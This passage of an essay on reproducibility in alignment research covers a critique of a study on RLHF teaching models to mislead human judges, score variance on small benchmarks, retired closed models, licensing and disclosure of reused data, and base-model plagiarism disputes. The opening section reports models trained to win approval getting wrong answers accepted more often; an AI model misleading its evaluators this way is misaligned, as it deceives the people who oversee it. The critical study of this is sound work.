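Missing details can also change what a result means. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF made models more convincing without making them noticeably more accurate. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

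Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge the model's answers from before and after RLHF, giving them three minutes per question and ten per program. The table covers cases the model got wrong both times.

| Task | Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
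| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose. Wen and colleagues wrote that theirs emerged from "standard, innocuous practices", which would mean ordinary developers could create such a model by accident.

#### What the code showed

Three other researchers downloaded the code to extend the work. Using the Chatbot Arena reward model, they reproduced the main pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The pre-PPO checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

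This made the critics suspicious enough to read the code closely. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to 482 before passing them to the model. When the critics gave GPT-4o both versions, it judged that most of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the story during PPO. So the model often had to guess, and the reward model could judge only how convincing the argument sounded. The program also cut short about 30% of the programming problems. The paper doesn't mention any of this.

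The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full story available to both models. They also switched to a model that could read longer texts and made it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level of guessing.

They then removed the story text again while keeping the new model and answer format. Accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The model or the answer format must therefore have contributed to that pattern, and the critics are wrong to attribute it entirely to the missing text.

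Their test was also limited to one of the three setups and involved no human judges. Each run needed eight A100 GPUs for about three days, and they could not afford more runs.

#### The reply

The original team replied that reinforcement learning software commonly truncates text, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long documents. The team had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. It still described the behaviour as unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

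Withholding the story is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but readers needed to know about it. It also differs from the human study, in which the judges had the passage. Truncating the model's own copy is harder to defend, because a developer who wants correct answers would not normally train a model on questions about text it can't see.

The story experiments are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though they still show that people accepted more wrong answers from models trained under these unusual conditions. The faults weaken the programming result less, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it. The critics also agree that training a model to win people's approval can give it an incentive to mislead them.

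Wen and colleagues checked their implementation by training with a perfectly accurate reward, which improved correctness. But this check replaced the reward model, so it could not show what the reward model was missing.

Someone with only the paper would have had little chance of finding these problems, because the 482-token limit was in the code and the preference for "B" was found by using the checkpoint. But the release lacked the SFT code, so the critics had to write their own from the team's description.

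### How much a score changes by chance

Even with complete files and no bugs, two runs of the same test rarely give the same score. A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed and other choices affect scores on mathematics tests, using nine models with about 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions.

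| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature (how random the choices are) | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p (how many unlikely tokens the model may pick) | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another |
| Testing software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |
| Prompt format | Lower scores without the model's usual chat template |

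The 4.5-point difference between testing programs comes from only four answers. Over three runs of 30 questions, one program gave 20 correct answers out of 90 and the other gave 16.

#### A 30-question test

If a model scores 50% on a test of 30 questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about nine percentage points. A rough 95% interval therefore runs from 32% to 68%. This is the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, and running the same test again removes only part of it.

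To see why, suppose that the model solves half of the questions 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With $K$ runs, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.16/K}{30}}.$$

The 0.09 comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the 0.16 from the model's inconsistency on each one. The standard error is 9.1 points after one run and 5.9 after ten. Even with unlimited runs it would be 5.5, and only more questions can bring it below that.

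Hochlehnert and colleagues report "±" figures that measure the spread between seeds, so they don't include the uncertainty from having few questions. The figures are more useful for comparing two models on the same test, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions.

A small DeepSeek model scored 28.7 ± 4.8 on AIME'24, averaged over ten runs. The OpenRS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for three models trained from it. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested these models, the best scored 31.3 ± 7.7. That gain of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be chance. DeepScaleR, built on the same DeepSeek model, gained 8.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, and kept an 8-point lead on the following year's questions.

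The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If a model misbehaves on about half of the questions, reducing the standard error to two percentage points takes 625 independent questions, and reducing it to one takes 2,500. Repeating a test also doesn't measure variation between training runs. The two failed summarizers would have failed however many times someone tested them, and it was only possible to see that they were unusual by training more models.

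### Closed models that companies retire

Many alignment datasets and scores depend on closed models that outsiders can't keep a copy of. GPT-4, for example, scored UltraFeedback's answers and graded Zephyr. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version for shutdown on 23 October. Researchers can still use the existing scores, but they can't use the same model to score new answers through OpenAI's standard service.

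The original emergent misalignment experiment will soon be impossible to reproduce. It used a fine-tuned GPT-4o. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organizations that had not used it before, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. According to OpenAI's November list, the remaining main versions of GPT-4o will shut down on 14 January, along with any models fine-tuned from them. After that, researchers will have only the open-model replications and any saved outputs.

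Researchers can't count on much warning before a model is retired, either. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons, but its deprecation list shows only three months for GPT-4o.

Nobody seems to have counted how much alignment research depends on retired models, but *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) provides a count for medicine. Its search of 61,077 abstracts found 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 papers. About 42% of these mentions were of models that had already shut down when the paper came out or were due to shut down within two years.

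That figure is already too low, because GPT-4o had no announced shutdown when Wolfrath and colleagues collected their dates, so they counted none of its 1,318 mentions. If all of those papers appeared within two years of the shutdown, the share would rise to 56%. Alignment researchers use open models more than doctors do, so the share in alignment research could be lower.

A closed model can also change while its name stays the same. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) warns that outputs can change without notice, and recommends that studies of closed models include at least one open model for comparison. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that researchers often don't explain why they chose a closed model, although the choice affects what they can conclude.

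A result may be hard to reproduce even with an open model if the model was run through somebody else's service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models on a commercial service, and four were no longer available there within ten weeks. Anyone with the weights can still run such a model, but they may not know which settings the service used.

### Data that changes or disappears

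Datasets are easier to copy than closed models, but they change too. Someone who downloads a dataset after a correction like UltraFeedback's may get a different file from the one earlier work used. Other data gets lost. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to rerun OpenAI's RLHF code from 2019. Some of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or disappeared, so the team used similar datasets without knowing whether this affected performance.

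Copyright creates a different problem, because the missing data may be illegal to share. At the end of 2020, EleutherAI released the Pile, the 886-gigabyte text collection later used to train Pythia. One of its 22 parts, Books3, made up about 12% of the total and came from a website that distributed pirated books. A Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 taken offline in July 2023, a few months after the Pythia paper appeared. By 2024 the Pile was also no longer available from its original site, though copies still circulated elsewhere.

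The withdrawal of Books3 didn't change the Pythia models, which had already been trained on it. Researchers can still download the checkpoints, test them and fine-tune them, as Huang and colleagues did for their summarizers. But it is now harder to repeat part of the training on altered text, as the Pythia study of gender bias did, because this requires the original text in its original order. A group must either find an unofficial copy of Books3 and accept the legal risk, or train without it, in which case the new model will differ from the original in more than the intended change.

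In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a dataset containing only text licensed for training. A group could use it to test whether a Pythia finding holds for models trained on other text. That would be a useful replication, but it can't show whether the original experiment was correct.

### What researchers can save

The easiest precaution is to record exact versions. "GPT-4" could mean any of several models, so an exact name such as "gpt-4-0613" is more useful. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require exact names. For a dataset, authors can give the revision identifier and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. Later researchers can use these identifiers to work out which model or dataset they need, but not to get it if, for example, the model has been retired.

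Saving every output lets researchers check an analysis even after the models are gone. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs from a study that ranked models by how consistently they answered the same request, and could still check the original analysis after half of the models had become unavailable. Sarkar found that two reasonable ways of combining repeated measurements gave different results for four of the eight models. In another analysis, the documentation described a tolerance as relative, but the code treated it as absolute. With a relative tolerance, 80 of the 98 cases count as stable, but only 50 do with an absolute one.

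However, researchers can't use saved outputs to answer questions that require running the model again. A ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had returned nothing, possibly because Sarkar's program stopped waiting too soon. By the time Sarkar suspected this, the service had withdrawn the model, so there was no way to check.

For open models, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper. This keeps the model available if its licence allows copying and somebody pays for the storage, but researchers also need software that can run it. Hochlehnert and colleagues released their code in a container, a package that includes the other programs the code depends on. A container fixes the software versions but not the hardware, and their tests found differences of several points between computer clusters.

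Old software can also stop working on new machines. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's 2019 code ran only on eight V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each and was incompatible with the newer A100. Hugging Face therefore rewrote the code with current software and compared the two versions while the old one still ran. Their learning curves were nearly identical, which is good evidence that the new code is a faithful substitute.

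Researchers can do something similar when a company announces that it will retire a model they use as a judge. OpenAI advises customers to send the same requests to the old and new models before switching. A research group could have both judges score the same saved answers and publish how often they disagree. Later groups could then tell whether a higher score might come from the change of judge. The comparison would be less reliable for answers unlike the saved ones, including those from much stronger models.

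## Crediting and disclosing what was reused

Exact version names and archived files help later researchers only if a paper states what it was built from. Authors who reuse datasets or models have three separate duties. Citation credits people for their work, licence compliance meets the owner's conditions for reuse, and disclosure tells readers what a result depends on so that they can judge it. Authors often treat these as one task and provide only a list of references.

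Argilla trained its model Notus on its rebuilt UltraFeedback pairs, following Hugging Face's recipe for Zephyr. That recipe starts from Mistral 7B and uses two datasets that OpenAI's models wrote or scored.

| Duty | What it involves for a model like Notus | How a developer could neglect only this duty |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Crediting the people behind Mistral 7B, the datasets and the recipe | List every component and include every licence, but cite none of the papers |
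| Licence compliance | Passing on the licence text and notices that came with Mistral's weights | Thank everyone by name, but publish the new weights without the licence |
| Disclosure | Stating which pairs it used, that GPT-4 rated the answers, and that some prompts came from TruthfulQA | Cite and license UltraFeedback correctly, but report a TruthfulQA score without mentioning the overlap |

In its model card, Argilla thanks the group that released UltraFeedback, Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook for the training code, and the Hugging Face team that had discussed the work with Argilla. It also explains that Zephyr's recipe worked without changes, so it could concentrate on the data. Readers can therefore tell that the pairs were new and most of the rest was borrowed. The card also links to the exact dataset and describes the scoring fault. Citing only the UltraFeedback paper would have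 credited its developers but left out all of this information.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist. In item 12, they report whether they have credited the creators of existing assets (code, data and models taken from elsewhere) and whether they have stated and respected the licences. Under the guidelines, authors should cite the original paper, give the version and name the licence. For a repackaged dataset, they should give both the original licence and any new one.

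Item 5 covers open access to data and code. Authors may answer "No", and reviewers can't reject a paper simply for withholding code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. But every paper must offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify its results. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language technology, also asks authors whether they cited the creators of what they used.

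*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026), a November 2026 paper from Amazon, shows how much these answers guarantee. It studies how DPO and related methods behave during training. Xu and colleagues answered "No" to item 5 because they had not released their code. They answered "Yes" to item 12 and named the license terms for nearly every dataset and model, from MIT for UltraFeedback to Google's own terms for Gemma 3.

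With that list, another group can find the public starting materials and see what it may do with them. But it can't download the preference pairs that Xu and colleagues generated. They describe the procedure, but repeating it would probably produce different pairs because the sampling is random. The other group also can't check the code for mistakes, as critics of Wen and colleagues' study did when they found the 482-token limit. The answer to item 12 omits the version of UltraFeedback used, although the guidelines call for versions. Readers also can't learn from the label "MIT" that GPT-4 supplied the scores.

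The paper released nothing new, so the checklist item on documenting new assets did not apply to it. This feature of the checklist is perverse, because a group can avoid having to document its pairs by keeping them private.

By contrast, Yeh and Li, who compared methods for cleaning preference data, released their code but named no licence in their justification for item 12. They too answered "Yes", explaining only that they had cited the relevant works. Someone who looked only at the answers to item 12 would think the two papers had done the same thing.

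A thorough statement needs only a couple of paragraphs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) names the licence of every base model in its experiments. Three of its four Qwen2.5 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3-billion-parameter one is for non-commercial use only. Gemma 2's code is under Apache 2.0, but its weights are not. A general statement about "open models" would miss these differences. The statement also includes a warning that people who share derived models should check the terms for their own base model, because the obligations differ between model families.

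### Documentation on the download page

Many people download a dataset without reading the paper behind it, so the dataset needs its own documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known formats. A datasheet records a dataset's contents, collection method, intended uses and license. A model card covers a model's performance, limitations and ethical considerations.

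Most uploaders leave much of this out. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, which found training datasets disclosed for 14%, information about bias for 18% and a licence for 32%. Jewitt and colleagues looked at all 1.9 million models on the site in August 2025 and found training datasets listed in the designated metadata fields for only 7.1%, and a base model for 29.6%. The samples differ, so the lower figure for training datasets doesn't prove that disclosure got worse. Many of these models are probably private experiments that nobody else uses, and disclosure may be better for well-known models.

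### Whether permissive licences come with their paperwork

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 have few conditions, but anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. In an audit of dataset licences, the Data Provenance Initiative reported that many datasets had no explicit licence and that some permissive labels conflicted with the terms of the underlying sources.

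Jewitt and colleagues examined whether datasets, models and applications labelled with a permissive licence include the text and notice that the licence requires. They traced chains from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub, and kept those in which all three had a permissive label.

| Type | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
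| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Anthropic labels HH-RLHF as MIT-licensed but doesn't include the full licence text. The Open Assistant dataset includes the licence text but no named copyright holder. Large organisations did no better than the rest. Of 462 items from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both the full licence text and a named copyright holder.

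The difference between the two sites probably comes more from their design than from their users' honesty. GitHub projects conventionally keep a licence file at the top level. On Hugging Face, uploaders pick a licence from a list, and the site displays it as a label. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) also finds that licensing practices on the two sites differ significantly.

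It is less clear how much this matters to a researcher. Jewitt and colleagues, who say they are not lawyers, warn that missing paperwork can put reuse outside the licence and leave the work under ordinary copyright. Still, a dataset owner's choice of the MIT label is good evidence that the owner meant to allow reuse, so a university group that trains on HH-RLHF seems unlikely to face a claim from Anthropic. A company about to sell a product has more reason to worry.

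Their figures on attribution need similar care. Where a model did have both parts, only 121 of 2,104 links from such a model to an application (5.75%) preserved its copyright notice. But the search identified applications by code that loads a model by name, so many of them may contain an instruction to download the weights rather than a copy, and a duty to keep notices on copies might not apply. The rate therefore shows how rarely applications credit the models they use, but is a poor estimate of how often people break a licence. For links from datasets to models, the rate was 16 of 58, and it remains unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

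### "Built with Llama" and other naming rules

Some developers write their own licences to ensure that users see where a model came from. Anyone who distributes Llama 4 or a model derived from it must include the licence agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama", according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires a derived model's name to begin with "Llama". Other terms restrict who may use the models. Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, and the terms have excluded people and companies based in the European Union from the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models. The EU exclusion could affect European research groups, which will never have enough users to need the separate licence.

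The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K3" on its interface. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, notes that the 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had a similar display rule, and that K3's also requires a separate agreement for any business that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. Neither rule applies to internal use. A university group that shares a fine-tuned copy only has to keep the notice and obey the law.

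In his October 2026 lecture, Lambert remarked that branding rules "largely have never stuck", and that courts have not tested much of what these licences contain. The names of four models, though a small sample, support his point about branding. Yeh and Li scored their models with URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, and only the last begins with "Llama". Skywork's flagship reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, also has the word later in its name. This placement may break Meta's rule, but a researcher can still tell from all four names which base model to look for.

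### Training on another model's answers

Licences can also cover a model's outputs. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred using Llama's outputs to train other AI models. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, with attribution. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) lists the changes between the two licences. The naming rule now extends to models trained on "any outputs or results".

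Llama 3.1 405B wrote part of Skywork's first preference collection. Read literally, Meta's licence would therefore require any model trained on that collection and then distributed to have a name beginning with "Llama", even if its base model came from Google. It is unclear whether this rule can bind somebody who only downloaded the dataset and never accepted the licence.

The same uncertainty affects data from closed models whose terms forbid using it to train competing models. The group that paid for GPT-4's ratings had to accept OpenAI's terms, but a student who downloads UltraFeedback under its MIT label may never have accepted them. Jewitt and colleagues cite Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley's argument that many such terms are more legally fragile than conditions written into a licence. A company would be unwise to rely on that argument without legal advice.

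Researchers have a duty to disclose what they reused, however the courts decide. A reader who knows that GPT-4 graded Zephyr's tests, but not that it also rated the answers used to train Zephyr, will think the grades are independent.

### Two disputes over unnamed base models

#### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, a team of three, two of them Stanford students, announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. Chinese internet users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) describes almost identical code and errors. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that ModelBest had also found that Llama3-V, like MiniCPM, could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. Two teams are unlikely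 to give their models such a rare skill independently, and even less likely to make the same mistakes.

The two Stanford students admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. They apologised to its makers for not checking properly. In Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*, one of them says that the third member wrote the code and did not respond when they asked him for the training code and proof of originality. The third member's side is missing from this coverage. China Daily found that his X account was now private and his website was gone.

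ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, expressed regret over the plagiarism and called for open cooperation. Its chief scientist, Liu Zhiyuan, said that AI develops quickly because people share algorithms, data and models worldwide, and hoped that the students would acknowledge their mistakes and make amends, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, condemned the plagiarism and praised MiniCPM. According to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), Chinese state media used the affair to disparage American research culture.

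Meta's licence for Llama 3 required the names of derived models to start with "Llama 3". MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 did not follow this rule. Llama3-V more or less did, although the project failed to credit its closest source.

#### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Users spotted references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reports criticism that Cursor had marketed the model as frontier-level without disclosing its Chinese base model.

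Cursor confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, its vice-president for developer education, said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which is a different quantity. Neither figure measures how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi, since behaviour learned early can survive a lot of later training.

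In a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), dated the same month, clearly credits Kimi K2.5 as the base model. It explains that Cursor compared possible base models on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of a program's state, and how well they predicted text from Cursor's own codebase. It then describes the further pretraining and reinforcement learning. The launch reached many more people but did not include this credit.

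Without seeing the partnership agreement, outsiders can't tell whether the licence required Cursor to display "Kimi K2.5" on its product's interface. A comment posted under *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes K2.5's licence, which has the same display rule and thresholds as K2's. The rule would have applied if Cursor's product was above either threshold, unless the partnership had other terms. Kimi K3's licence, published in July, explicitly exempts use through certified partners, so a company using K3 that way can leave the model's name off its product and still comply.

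So researchers can't rely on a licence to inform them. Anyone who tested a finding on both Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 in the days after the launch could have counted them as two independent models.

Naming a base model can also hurt a company. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, describes a November report by two US House committees. Cursor's developer told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. This doesn't show why Cursor kept quiet in March, but American companies clearly have a motive to be vague about Chinese components.

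### Do leaderboards punish developers who release their data?

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang argues that current benchmark leaderboards penalise openness, because outsiders can find leaked test data only in training sets they can search. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay extra for quality, so honest sellers leave. Developers who train reward models in the open might leave the field for the same reason.

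The argument doesn't require anybody to cheat. Suppose a developer has a probability $q$ of including test questions by accident, outsiders find such a leak with probability $d$, and being flagged does as much harm as losing $c$ points on the leaderboard. The expected cost is

$$q \times d \times c.$$

With invented values of $q = 0.3$ and $c = 5$, a developer who publishes their data ($d = 0.8$) expects to lose 1.2 points, while an equally careful developer who withholds it ($d = 0.1$) expects to lose 0.15. Publishing is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the difference of about one point.

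Skywork's history fits this account. Lambert flagged its models on the leaderboard after searching its first preference collection, and Skywork withheld the data for its second series. But Skywork hasn't said that the flag was the reason, and the second collection was hundreds of times larger, which makes it harder to release for other reasons. The flag also did little lasting harm, since the retrained models scored higher.

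There is little sign yet that honest developers have stopped releasing their work. NVIDIA released HelpSteer3 after HelpSteer2, and Ai2 later published Olmo 3 with all its data. But neither depends on leaderboard positions for its income, so one would expect them to be the last to stop. Wang also has a stake in the question, as first author of HelpSteer2. The incentive to stop is real, but its effect on what developers release is unproven.

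Wang's most immediate remedy is for leaderboards to label each model as open-source, open-weight or closed. This takes almost no effort, and unlike a contamination flag, it gives developers no reason to hide their data. A leaderboard could also mark models with private data as "not checked", so that readers don't take a missing flag as evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

A single label would still miss part of the problem. Skywork trained a Llama 3.1 model and a newer Qwen3 model on the same preference pairs, and the Llama model scored 6.4 points higher across seven benchmarks and 13.4 points higher on RM-Bench. Wang suggests that some contamination could come from how Llama interacts with the preference data. If so, publishing every pair would not expose it, because Meta's pretraining data would remain private. A reward-model leaderboard could instead copy the format of the European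 Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry, which has separate fields for each stage's data and weights.

### Is it practical to credit every ancestor?

Developers can object that a modern dataset has too many ancestors to acknowledge. Li and colleagues traced a family tree of 430 datasets, and no paper has room to discuss hundreds of sources.

This is a fair objection to citing everyone, but those 430 datasets had 971 links between them, or about 2.3 direct parents each. If every developer recorded just the direct parents in machine-readable form, anyone could reconstruct the whole tree. Software developers already keep a similar record, called a "bill of materials", which lists a program's components and their licences. Standards bodies are extending the format to datasets and models.

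In this scheme, one missing entry breaks the chain. If developers record each link with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of tracing an ancestor $k$ steps back is $p^k$. At the 29.6% rate for base models on Hugging Face, the chance for three steps is 2.6%. At 90%, it would be 73%. The 29.6% figure understates how often developers record base models, because some of the other models were trained from scratch and have none to list. Hugging Face is in the best position to raise the rate, for example by asking uploaders to name a base model or state that there isn't one. It could also add the full licence text automatically when somebody picks MIT.

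Citation can then stay selective. Argilla's acknowledgement thanked only the people whose dataset, code and advice it had used directly, which is reasonable. Disclosure sometimes has to go further back. TruthfulQA was two steps away from Notus, inside a dataset that Argilla had only re-paired, but anyone reading a TruthfulQA score for Notus needs to know it was there. Readers also need to know about a judge model that rated the training answers, or a base model shared by two supposedly independent results. When a developer doesn't know what went into a parent, as with Llama 3.1's pretraining data, the right entry is "unknown", so that the next group can at least see where the record stops.
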